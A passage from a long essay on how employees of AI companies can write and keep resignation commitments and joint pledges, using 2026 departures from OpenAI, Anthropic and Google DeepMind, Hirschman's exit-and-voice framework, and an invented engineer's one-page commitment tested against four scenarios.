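*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that this hardly matters, because companies can't do without dozens of top researchers and would look terrible if they tried to fire them. That is plausible for star researchers but less comforting to a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking information about experiments with a model design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The essay says that the accusations now seem to be false and that OpenAI probably wanted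 to make an example of somebody. That is a commentator's interpretation, but the dismissals might well frighten potential signers even if OpenAI had good grounds.

Pledges that cover several companies can also run into competition law. The Irish Times reports that AI companies fear they might break it if they agreed with each other to slow down. Workers have more freedom to combine, and *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes a scenario in which groups of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuse to build a risky design as long as the other group does the same. It concedes that this may be on the border of legality, particularly if it looks like a private deal between the two chief executives. The exemption for workers covers people pursuing their own interests as workers, and courts have refused it to unions that combine with employers to limit competition. Organisers of a conditional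 pledge would therefore be wise not to let executives sign it.

The researcher and her colleagues could draft a pledge with these difficulties in mind:

> If at least 80 people at each of three leading AI companies, including mine, sign this pledge, I will say within seven days whether I still intend to act. If at least 50 at each company say yes, I will stop all work for two months, starting on the same day as the others, unless my company first restores the staff and the six weeks it used to allow for safety tests. I may withdraw freely until 60 people at my company have signed, and after that only with thirty days' notice. I will tell the other signers if my employer offers me money to stay.

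No single company can veto this pledge, and it can survive some of its 80 signers dropping out. The demand concerns the testers' workload as well as the danger to the public, which strengthens their argument that the law protects them. Signers from other teams would have a weaker argument. Any signer should ask a labour lawyer whether she counts as a supervisor before signing.

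## Acting when a limit is crossed

Signers of the joint pledge have a date to confirm and a date to stop. An employee acting alone has to set her own dates, probably while her manager is telling her that nothing serious has happened. Suppose the hypothetical researcher's company releases a model with a safety report that leaves out one of the tests listed in the policy of 1 March. Under her third draft, she has sixty days to resign, and most of them could pass before she decides anything.

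### A timetable for sixty days

| Day | What she does | What may slow her down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the safety report when the company releases the model | She assumes the omission is a clerical error |
| 2 | Writes down the facts and compares them with her trigger | She wants to have the full picture first |
| 3 | Asks a manager about the test, with a reply due in two weeks, and calls a meeting of her judges | She doesn't want to seem hostile |
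| 17 | Reads the reply, or notes that there isn't one | The manager promises to look into it |
| 18 | Meets her judges | One of them is away |
| 19–59 | Sees a lawyer, looks for work and decides what to say publicly | Some of her shares vest on day 75 |
| 60 | Hands in her notice, if she hasn't already | The company announces a review |

In her note on day 2, she should separate what she saw, what somebody told her and what she is guessing. If she waits a month to write it, her memory of the event will be mixed with the company's explanation of it. She should leave confidential details on the company's systems or discuss them with her lawyer, and she should not copy any files. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* relays OpenAI's statement that the three safety researchers it dismissed had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whether or not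 that was true, an employee who takes documents home gives her company the same grounds for dismissing her.

She then reads the exact words of her trigger and records whether it has been met, as yes, no or cannot tell. Whether the company had a good reason is a separate question. Her terms already allow for better tests, but only if both her observers accept them. Her draft counts the sixty days from the release, so if she learned of the omission on day 50, she would have ten days left. It would be better to count from the day she first had credible evidence, and to put that date in the note.

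On day 3 she writes to one manager who has the power to fix the problem. She asks whether the company completed the test and, if not, whether it will withdraw the model, because "I'm worried about our testing" would invite a conversation rather than a definite answer. The first question can clear up a mistake in the report. The second is useful only if the answer could change what she does, and her third draft gives the company no chance to put things right. She could add a period for this beforehand, such as the thirty days in the good-reason clause. Asking while she still works there may also preserve legal protection that she could lose by resigning first.

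A request with no deadline can go unanswered. The junior policy staff who reviewed Turner's proposal for Google's military contracts told him to expect an answer in months, but Google signed the Pentagon deal within weeks. Throughout March, other managers had assured him that the company would never sign. Before she asks, the researcher should decide to treat a reassurance with no date or document as no reply.

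She asks her judges for an extra meeting the same day, because it requires two weeks' notice. They can compare the published report with the policy of 1 March without hearing any secrets. If they can't tell whether the company ran the test, she treats it as a crossed yellow line and explains in writing why she is staying. If they decide that the company crossed the limit, her terms require her to resign.

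Someone whose limit concerns her own work has milder options. She can tell her manager in writing which task she refuses and what she would do instead, early enough for the company to reassign the task, although most American employers could lawfully dismiss her for that. She can also ask to move to another project. Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google on tools for designing AI chips, looked into moving before he left in September 2026. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he found it "practically impossible" to reach a project that wasn't helping to speed up AI. An employee can find out in her first month whether such a project exists, before she needs one.

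Before she gives notice, she also needs to decide what she will say publicly, because the company may offer her an exit agreement that restricts what she can say. A useful statement would include the condition, the event, what she asked the company and what it answered. She can write most of it on day 18.

### Where the time goes

The longest delays in acting seem to come before anyone starts keeping track of the time. According to The Irish Times, Jacob Coxon told a reporter that his decision to leave Anthropic was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". People usually decide this way, but it means there was no particular day on which he should have begun to act.

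Sofia Liguori knew when her limit had been crossed. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped work the day after Google announced its classified deal in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. For those six months she was neither working normally nor free to speak. A deadline for resigning might have shortened this period. Using sick leave to protest is also risky, since an employer may treat it as misconduct.

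David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, gave a public hint a month before he left. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes his post saying that the company was changing by the day, "but I do not know whether we are changing fast enough". The post would have made a good yellow line if he had added what he needed to see and by when. O'Callahan had a date in mind because he wanted to leave before a backpacking trip with friends, and he said the timing had nothing to do with other people's resignations.

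Pay causes a more predictable delay. If the researcher gets a $400,000 grant each year, and each grant vests quarterly in equal amounts over four years, she eventually receives about $100,000 in shares every three months. Waiting past day 60 for the next vesting date gains her about $100,000, but she will have the same reason to wait three months later. The safest rule is to fix her last day before she looks at the vesting calendar.

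### The resignations of 2026

Nobody in the table below is known to have said beforehand what would make them leave. On 1 January, Turner recorded a forecast of whether he would leave Google DeepMind within the year, but this did not commit him to anything. The right-hand column lists what happened after each resignation, whether or not the resignation contributed to it.

| Who left | Stated reason | What visibly followed |
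|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February | Nothing specific | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause two weeks later |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February | Advertising, and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users | No known change of plan |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March | A Pentagon deal announced before its limits were clear | OpenAI defended the deal |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, about August | Doubt that Anthropic's existence was good for the world | Nothing known |
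| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September | Two companies racing towards superintelligence | Colleagues agreed in public, and both chief executives spoke of slowing down |
| Robert O'Callahan, Google, September | His team was making AI cheaper and faster | Nothing known |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October | A culture of fixing failures after release | OpenAI described its plans for better monitoring |
| Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind, October | Military contracts and weak oversight of them | Google said staff had channels for concerns |

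The reasons people give for resigning vary greatly in how much an employer could learn from them. Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) called the letter cryptic. A manager who wanted to prevent a similar resignation wouldn't know what to change. Hitzig, who resigned the same week in a newspaper essay, named a single business decision.

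Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, was nearly as specific. In posts quoted in NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she called surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected mainly to the process, and spoke warmly of Altman and her team. If she had told OpenAI in January that she would leave over a deal made without that deliberation, the company could have weighed losing her against the advantages of announcing early, though it might well have gone ahead anyway.

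Robinson objected to OpenAI's habits rather than to one event. He had overseen the safety reports for twelve launches and helped to draft the framework by which OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises his objection to releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted an approach closer to how people run nuclear power stations and airports. Such a worry is hard to turn into a trigger because no single launch need cross a line. But he could have counted, for example, the launches for which his team had asked for more time and not got it.

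Zarkesh explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he left partly because he was no longer confident the world was better off with Anthropic in it. His wording nearly matches the softest of Hatfield-Dodds's conditions, that Anthropic is net bad for the world. Both may have applied the test sincerely, even though Hatfield-Dodds saw many of the same events at the company and, as far as anyone knows, stayed.

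Little is known about what these people gave up beyond their jobs. Coxon left before his equity had vested. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so if his first grant vested evenly over four years, he would have kept a little under half of it. He also left about three months before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to IBTimes UK, Liguori spoke to the BBC despite contractual restrictions, so she took a legal risk as well as a financial one. Others left in the same months over similar fears, including Joe Benton of Anthropic and Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind.

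Some of these people may not have influenced the company decisions that came after they acted. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because, according to its head of safety systems, the model had done badly in alignment tests. Robinson's essay appeared on 3 October, so it can't have caused the cancellation, and nobody has reported that his resignation did. In its reply, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training, but it didn't say that it was doing either because of him.

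The evidence of influence is strongest for Coxon. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. The reporting does not show that Coxon caused Amodei's essay or Altman's promise.

Others had made Coxon's accusation before, but this time colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were more concerned.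 A company can dismiss one person who leaves as disillusioned or eager for attention, but would find it hard to dismiss two of its own team leaders that way.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that stops them from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives complaints time to work.

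Hirschman thought the option to leave (exit) could make complaints (voice) either more or less effective. Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from somebody who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and their complaints would have been the most effective. His examples included parents who move their children from a low-quality state school to a private one, after which the state school gets fewer complaints and has less reason to improve.

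An employee who declares a red line can stay and argue while her managers know what would make her resign. The people who resigned in 2026 had not declared red lines, at least in public. Their employers learned only after making a decision that it would lead someone to resign, so the departures could influence only later decisions, through publicity or the loss of the employees' work.

Some testimony suggests that companies respond when people leave and give a clear reason. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* quotes his claim that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he gives no numbers. He is also describing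 candidates who turned a company down, which hurts it less than losing employees. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on several people giving the same specific reason. Employees who leave over the same contract might therefore do well to agree on how to state their objection.

Hirschman also noticed that people who leave an organization can still be affected by what it does. A parent who moves her child to a private school still lives among people whom the state school educated. Similarly, resigning wouldn't protect a researcher from a catastrophe she thinks her company might cause. So she has a better reason than a dissatisfied customer to stay and argue, and a reason to keep arguing after she has left.

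### The person who would replace her

The most common argument for staying is that somebody else would take the job. O'Callahan mostly accepted this. He thought his leaving would slow AI development very little, because so many others were still working on it, but he pointed out that it would still have some effect.

People often apply the argument that an employee would be replaced to either the good or the harm a person does, but not to both. If a safety researcher's work does 10 units of good a year and her likely successor's would do 8, her leaving would lose 2 units a year, not 10. If her colleague in capabilities does 10 units of harm a year and his successor would do 9, his leaving would prevent 1 unit a year. Being replaceable reduces both the good she does by staying and the harm he does. Someone who says that her resignation would change nothing because she is easy to replace can't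 also say that the company depends on her influence.

A more careful version of the argument is that her successor would be just as skilled but less worried. That may be true, since a company in a hurry has little reason to look for hesitant people. A case at OpenAI is weak evidence against it. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left earlier in 2026, and his successor, Saachi Jain, explained the bad test results when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. One case can't show what Heidecke would have done, and a failure that serious might have stopped anyone. Still, a successor has her own views, and the employee may be imagining someone worse than the person who would replace her.

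Zarkesh describes the same habit of mind in a whole company. If Anthropic's staff believe they are more responsible than their rivals, they have an altruistic reason to stay ahead, and each compromise that keeps them ahead becomes easier to justify. Thinking better of their rivals would weaken that justification, so the staff have an incentive to think badly of them. An employee who stays because she believes her replacement would be reckless has a similar incentive to think badly of that person. She could ask someone outside the company to describe the people who have recently taken such jobs.

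Hirschman raised the same worry about schools, that all the careful people will leave, and it grows as more of them go. This hasn't happened on any scale at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026) reports that the company's share-offering documents list "regrettable attrition", which usually means the loss of people an employer wanted to keep, at 1 per cent for the twelve months to September. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees, so about fifty people left in this way at most, and fewer if the rate was based on average headcount, because the company was growing rapidly. Anthropic credits its culture, but the approaching sale of shares would also have kept people there. The figure covers every kind of job, so a handful of departures could still matter if they all came from one safety team.

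### What happens to a threat she doesn't carry out

Turner's warning that people will discount the next promise from a signer who stays silent can be put in numbers. Suppose her managers think it equally likely that she means her red line and that she is bluffing. If she means it, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will leave when they cross it. If she is bluffing, she will certainly stay. They cross it and she stays. The chance that she meant it is now

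(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9 per cent.

After one episode, her odds fall from even to about one in eleven, and the next colleague who announces a red line may start with worse odds because of her. These invented figures don't account for anything she says about her decision. If her judges find that the condition didn't occur, and she publishes their finding, her managers have much less reason to think she was bluffing. The argument also applies only to limits that other people know about, because someone who ignores a private list weakens only her own belief that she will act on it.

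Leaving also makes it easier to speak and can change what she thinks, though she will still owe her former employer confidentiality and may have signed other restrictions. Zarkesh spent the three months after his departure in hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. He had questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but says he didn't fully appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. People who have resigned may be motivated reasoners too, and he now has new friends and a decision to justify. Still, his experience suggests that an employee should talk to such people before day 60, while the conversations can still affect what she does.

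A former employee gains this freedom but loses access to inside information. Within a few months, she no longer knows what her company is testing, and her warnings start to go out of date. Robinson could write with authority about twelve launches, but he won't have inside knowledge of the next one.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis argues for staying from a much more senior position. He and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 under an agreement that, by his account in a passage quoted by Turner, ruled out using its technology "for military or intelligence purposes". He later tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Google's chief executive refused. Hassabis came to think that such a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis anyway. He thinks it is better to be trusted by the people who make the decisions and to be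 present when they make them.

Formal power doesn't guarantee control over a company's decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated as chief executive within five days. Someone without formal power can sometimes stop a bad idea before it reaches a vote, though nobody outside the company will hear about it.

Turner answers that a person with a seat at the table faces the same crisis as a board would, but in private. That person also owns shares, likes their colleagues and thinks of themselves as part of the company. Turner adds that Hassabis had his seat throughout the negotiations with the Pentagon, yet the reported contract contains no binding limit on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Turner would expect better results if the seat were worth as much as Hassabis thinks.

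He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, which suggests that internal objections sometimes succeed. But he replies that although a review can stop an obvious weapons contract, the classified deal permits any lawful use, so Google may never learn of a use that someone should stop.

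Turner's position seems stronger, mainly because his opponent's is so hard to test. If the company behaves well, the opponent can credit the insider's influence, and if it behaves badly, the opponent can say it would have behaved worse without the insider. An employee who stays to influence the company can make her own reasoning testable by writing down what she expects her influence to achieve. She might predict that the next military contract will contain at least one limit the customer can't waive, and promise to reconsider staying if it doesn't. She should choose a decision she expects to take part in, because a contract that a junior engineer never sees would test other people's influence rather than hers.

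### Disagreeing in public without leaving

An employee can also stay and say openly that she thinks her company, or the whole industry, is doing something dangerous. In 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether safety researchers should do this, and in particular whether those who would prefer a halt to the race towards superintelligence should say so publicly.

A campaigner who had written a book calling for a halt to AI development argued that employees who want one should say so. In the campaigner's experience, policymakers notice that the people building AI rarely ask anyone to stop them, and conclude that the danger can't be very serious. Company leaders often say that there are risks, but that is quite different from researchers saying that they do this work only because others are doing it too, and would rather everyone stopped. The campaigner thought that even twelve respected people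 at one company could make such statements normal there, and in time make it easier for the chief executive to say the same.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed, partly because the researcher doubted that a halt was politically achievable and thought the safety problem might be solvable without one. The researcher also expected public statements to either go unnoticed or annoy the people whose cooperation he or she needed. Many safety staff sincerely opposed a halt, so outsiders would hear only another disagreement among experts. The researcher would have been "pretty shocked" to see more than fifty company employees make such a statement, and recommended writing a memo for colleagues instead. The campaigner readily agreed that an honest attempt to change minds inside the company was probably worth even more, at least from someone who wasn't well known.

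They disagreed more sharply about interviews. The DeepMind researcher believed that large companies let staff talk to journalists and podcasts as long as they avoid remarks that would make an embarrassing headline. Someone who broke this rule would probably lose permission to give interviews rather than her job, unless she kept giving them against instructions. Audiences should therefore assume that anyone speaking for a big company is holding something back. The researcher admitted that some listeners would be misled, but thought this was an acceptable trade-off.

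The campaigner saw this restriction as a reason to leave. Companies cite their safety research to justify continuing dangerous work. A safety researcher who may appear in public only if she sounds calmer than she is helps to reassure people who ought to be worried. The campaigner thought that she could do similar research elsewhere, and that resigning over the restriction would make news.

The disagreement is about how much a listener would learn from her real opinion and how much influence she would lose by giving it. Events in 2026 bear on both questions. More than 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, far more than the fifty that would have been so surprising, though they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a halt. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks spoke at least as bluntly as the campaigner had hoped, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that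 AI companies needed to slow down. None of the three is known to have suffered for it.

That is encouraging, but the timing was favourable. Amodei had been warning of similar dangers for years, and within days he published his own call for slower progress. Staff risk less by saying that the industry is moving too fast when their chief executive agrees than by saying that their company has signed a bad contract. During the 2025 debate, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee said that expressing such views inside the company wasn't particularly costly, but didn't expect the same to be true at other companies. Liguori's description of Google DeepMind, where she said people felt watched, suggests that the employee was right to be cautious about other companies.

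An employee who wants to make her argument publicly can limit the risk by making it inside the company first, so that her managers don't first learn of it from the press. She can also say that she is posting in a personal capacity and not for her company, as Marks, who works at Anthropic, did. She should keep to public facts, and check what her contract allows before criticising a particular customer or product.

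A less obvious danger of public dissent is that an organization can tolerate dissenters while discounting what they say. Hirschman described this in the American government during the Vietnam War. Some officials who privately opposed the war stayed on, and each felt more necessary as the war got worse. The administration could tolerate them as its official doubters. They eased their consciences by speaking up at meetings, while everyone else learned to predict and discount their objections. Hirschman thought that by accepting this role, they had given up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. An AI company's leaders could easily come to welcome worried researchers in the same way, especially if the researchers' candour helps the company recruit.

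Kirsch avoided that role. In September, while he still worked at Google DeepMind, he wrote publicly that he was worried AI would kill everyone. He resigned in October, and Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes his view that the company's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work. He hadn't announced any condition, so his managers couldn't know how close he was to leaving. If the researcher criticises a release in public, she can let her managers know how close she is by adding a deadline for an answer and saying what she will do if she doesn't get one. Her terms should also say that a public statement may satisfy a yellow line, which requires only an explanation from her, but never a red one.

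## Testing a complete commitment on four cases

An employee usually discovers a gap in her terms when something happens that they don't cover, and by then it is too late to fix it. She can look for gaps earlier by imagining what her company might do and checking whether her terms cover it.

Ruth is an invented engineer, and her company, her terms and the sums of money are also invented. She works on how her company's language models use other software, and she wants her whole commitment to fit on one page.

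> **An invented commitment, dated 1 January**
>
> **Hard trigger: testing.** The company releases a model to the public without completing every safety test listed in its policy of 1 December. I have kept a copy.
>
> **Hard trigger: weapons.** The company lets a customer use a model I work on to choose or attack human targets without a person approving each attack.
>
> **Soft trigger.** I conclude that my work does more harm than good. I will not count my pay, shares or planned donations as reasons to stay.
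>
> **Yellow line.** If the company removes or weakens a rule in its December policy, or my board cannot tell whether a trigger has occurred, I will tell the board in writing within thirty days whether I would take this job today.
>
> **Board.** Three people with no financial tie to the company will decide by majority whether a trigger has occurred and whether I have acted. They may answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
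>
> **Action.** I will hand in my notice within thirty days of the first credible evidence that a trigger has occurred.
>
> **Stake.** A lawyer holds $100,000 of my savings. If the board finds that I missed the deadline, it will publish its finding and the lawyer will give the money to a charity that none of us cares about.
>
> **Changes.** I may change these terms by writing to the board, and any change takes effect after six months.

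Under the earlier cost model, these terms should be enough for Ruth to keep her commitment. Suppose leaving would cost her $700,000. Staying would cost her the equivalent of $500,000 in conscience. If people found out, she would also lose the $100,000 stake and the equivalent of $400,000 in reputation and friendships. With a 90 per cent chance that they find out, the expected cost of staying is $950,000, which is $250,000 more than leaving.

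### The company openly breaks a rule

On 3 March the company releases a model and announces that it skipped the biological-weapons test because a rival was about to launch. The testing trigger, the board and the deadline all work in this case. Anyone can compare the announcement with the December policy, the board needs only one meeting to answer yes, and Ruth has until 2 April to hand in her notice.

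They work partly because the trigger specifies tests rather than risk ratings. A researcher who left METR for OpenAI in 2026 wrote that GPT-5.6 seemed to belong in the "High" category for AI self-improvement under OpenAI's own framework. A model belongs there if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have data he hadn't seen. If Ruth had promised to leave when her company rated a model's risk too low, even an obvious breach could look like a disagreement about measurement.

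Her terms fail if the company tries to put things right. Suppose it withdraws the model on 12 March and runs the test. Ruth still has to leave, although the company has just done what she wanted. She could add this:

> If the company withdraws the model or completes the missing tests before my deadline, I will treat the release as a yellow line instead. I will allow this only once.

Without the last sentence, the company could release every model untested and finish the tests three weeks later.

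Colleagues might also ask Ruth to wait while they organise a petition. She can sign it, but she shouldn't extend her deadline, because a petition may fail, as the one against Google's classified deal did.

### The company rewrites the rule first

In this case the company publishes a new policy on 1 May that replaces the list of tests with a promise to test each model "as appropriate". On 20 November it releases a model without the biological-weapons test. Ruth tied her trigger to the December policy, so it fires in November despite the change. The yellow line also works, since it obliges her to write to the board in May.

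The clause on changes fails. Suppose Ruth finds the new policy sensible, as most of her colleagues do, and on 10 May she tells the board that her trigger should follow it. Her change takes effect on 10 November, ten days before the release, so she can stay. She may have been sincere in May, when nobody was offering her anything and no untested model was about to be released.

Google took even longer, removing the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, almost fifteen months before the classified deal became public. Under Ruth's rule, an employee who had loosened her terms in the week of Google's announcement would have been free of the old ones by August 2025. Even a twelve-month wait would have ended before the deal, so a waiting period can be too short when a company changes slowly.

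Requiring the board's consent would help more than a longer wait:

> I may tighten these terms at once. I may loosen them only if two members of the board agree, and the old terms will still apply for six months after that.

This also lets her adopt a stricter limit without waiting six months, as her original clause required.

Keeping a dated copy of a policy doesn't help with anything the policy left undefined. Critics have complained that Anthropic trained models at the third of its safety levels before defining the "warning sign evaluations" that were supposed to come first. An employee whose trigger depended on those evaluations would have had nothing to check. They also complained that Anthropic quietly narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic may have had good reasons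 in both cases, but a quiet change like this would cross Ruth's yellow line only if somebody noticed it. She could attach a description of each test to her copy of the policy, including how long it takes and what counts as failing. One board member could also compare the old and new versions whenever the company publishes a revision.

### A use that nobody can see

Suppose a defence ministry uses Ruth's model on a classified network to choose targets, and nobody approves the individual attacks. Her weapons trigger looks clear-cut, because either a person approved each attack or nobody did. But Ruth has no security clearance, and her company may not know what the ministry is doing. The board has no evidence, so she will probably carry on working as before. If a rumour reached the board, it could only answer that it cannot tell whether the trigger has been met, and Ruth would owe the board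 a letter.

Under its deal with the Pentagon, Google may be unable to see how its AI is used. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon gets access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) says that managers reassured staff that it was only API access. With ordinary API access, the provider can scan requests for misuse. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's isolated network and that they send nothing back. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by ClearanceJobs, agrees that Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses its AI there. Even a company that insists on limits may not know whether its customer respects them. Turner notes that Anthropic's chief executive still did not know what role, if any, its model had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

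Ruth has a better chance of finding out what her company has permitted. She could therefore tie the trigger to the contract:

> **Hard trigger: weapons (revised).** The company agrees to supply a model I work on to a military or intelligence agency, and the terms either do not forbid using the model to choose or attack human targets without a person approving each attack, or do not let the company stop such use. Credible press reports of the terms count as evidence unless the company publishes terms that show otherwise.

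Google's contract would have met this trigger. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the clause on autonomous weapons covers "target selection". But Google has no veto, so the contract would have met the trigger even if the clause's "should not" were binding.

OpenAI's contract is harder to judge. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. OpenAI might be able to stop a forbidden use by changing a filter, but only if the filter can detect it. Turner adds that some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract. Ruth's board would probably say that it cannot tell, and she would have to explain in writing why she was staying.

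A simpler trigger, such as "the company supplies the military", would be easier to check but much too broad. The Next Web reports that Google had already made Gemini available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems. An engineer with the simpler trigger might have had to resign over software that people used to write memos. The revised trigger can also make Ruth leave too early, because the customer may never do what the contract permits. She accepts that risk because she would probably never find out if the customer did.

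The thirty-day deadline is also demanding. Google confirmed the deal on 28 April, so the deadline would have been 28 May. Turner left on 9 June, though he may have given notice earlier, and he expected René Mayrhofer's notice period to start in mid-June. Neither is known to have set himself a deadline, but if people who felt so strongly about the deal took about six weeks, Ruth should expect to find thirty days difficult.

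### A payment on day 23

In the fourth case, the company has released an untested model and Ruth has a week left to hand in her notice. Her manager offers her $600,000, payable if she is still there in a year.

The clause on changes works well here because, if Ruth rewrote her terms that day, the new ones would not apply until more than five months after her deadline. The board also works, since it can publish a finding against her if she stays.

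The stake fails because it is too small. The offer raises Ruth's cost of leaving from $700,000 to $1.3 million, while her cost of staying remains $950,000. To make staying as expensive as leaving, she would need a stake of about $490,000, nearly five times what the lawyer holds. The company, which has far more money than Ruth, could then raise its offer.

She would do better to make the payment worthless to her:

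> If the company offers me extra money or shares after a trigger, I will tell the board within two days. If I stay and receive any of it, I will give it all to the charity that would receive my stake.

If Ruth keeps this promise, the offer doesn't increase what she would lose by leaving. It matters that she doesn't care about the charity, because she could easily talk herself into staying if she thought the $600,000 would pay for malaria nets. In the discussion of Gao's pledge, one participant suggested that employees could resist pressure more easily if they "burned" nearly everything they earned above about $100,000 by giving it to a random, ineffective charity.

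An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's announcement had seriously considered irrevocably committing all their shares to donations. The employee did not expect this to affect their own decisions much, but thought that in a crisis it might be useful to have a staff member who was visibly free of financial bias. Donating to a good cause could do this, because outsiders would know that the employee wasn't getting rich by staying. Donating would help Ruth less, because she worries about her own reasons for staying.

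The new clause is weak because Ruth would have to keep it just after breaking her main promise. She should therefore tell her manager about the clause when she first raises the missing test, because the company has little reason to offer money she has said she will give away. She could also hand in her notice on day 10, so that an offer on day 23 would have to persuade her to withdraw a resignation her colleagues already knew about.

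A company can also fund a departing employee's next venture, as Google did for Jeff Dean. If Ruth's employer funded her start-up and she continued to improve the employer's models from there, she would have kept her promise to hand in her notice while doing much the same work. She could prevent this by promising to take no money or contracts from the company for a year.

### A release that should not make her leave

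In a variation on the first case, keeping the commitment would be a mistake. In June, criminals discover how to make the company's current model break into hospital computers. Ruth's team repairs the model in five days. One of the listed tests takes six weeks, so the company releases the repaired model without it, says so publicly and starts the test that afternoon. The testing trigger is met, and the company cannot finish the test before Ruth's deadline. But she chose that trigger as a sign that the company was being careless, and here it has replaced a dangerous model with a safer one, so she ought to stay.

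On the day of the release, Ruth writes to her board proposing an exception for urgent repairs. Under her amendment rule, the exception would take effect in December, but her notice is due in July. Even with the board's consent, the old terms would still apply for six months under the revised clause. The rule applies to her exactly as it did when her manager offered her $600,000. In both cases she wants to change her terms after a trigger has fired, and may feel that she has a good reason.

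If her commitment has no exception, her best option is probably to stay, publish her reasons and let the lawyer give away the $100,000. She can do this because the stake is fairly small. If she had staked $490,000 to protect herself against retention payments, she might have left a job she should have kept.

Ruth could instead let her board waive a trigger, provided she writes this into her terms beforehand. Whether that is wise depends on how lenient the board is. Suppose her triggers would fire in ten of the situations she can imagine, and leaving would be right in eight and wrong in two. In every case in the table, the board grants 90 per cent of the waivers it should.

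| Share of undeserved waivers the board grants | Mistaken resignations avoided | Justified resignations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 4 |

With the strict board, the waiver is worth having unless failing to leave when she should is more than 2.25 times as bad as leaving when she shouldn't (1.8 ÷ 0.8). With the lenient board, it is worth having only if failing to leave is less than 0.45 times as bad (1.8 ÷ 4). Ruth can't be sure which kind of board she has, so she should keep the power narrow:

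> The board may waive a trigger if all three members agree and the company's action clearly reduced the danger the trigger was meant to detect. The members must not consider how useful I am to the company.

The last sentence matters because almost any engineer can find a reason her team needs her. In June, the board could grant the waiver without considering whether the engineer's team needed her, because the repaired model was safer than the one it replaced.

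### What an outsider should ask

A colleague, journalist or campaigner who wants to know how much weight to put on somebody's commitment can ask five questions:

- Can anyone check whether the trigger has occurred?
- Who is watching?
- What has the person promised to do, and by when?
- What would breaking the promise cost?
- Who can change it?

The researcher who moved from METR to OpenAI published some of his plans the day before he started. His job was to measure and model how AI might speed up its own development. If his team could not publish something meaningful within four to six months, he thought the work could easily do more harm than good, and he would "probably" quit or move to safer work inside the company. Anyone can check whether the deadline has passed, but people could disagree about what counts as meaningful. One critic predicted that he would produce a chart that helped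 OpenAI raise money, which would count as a publication but might not inform the public as he hoped.

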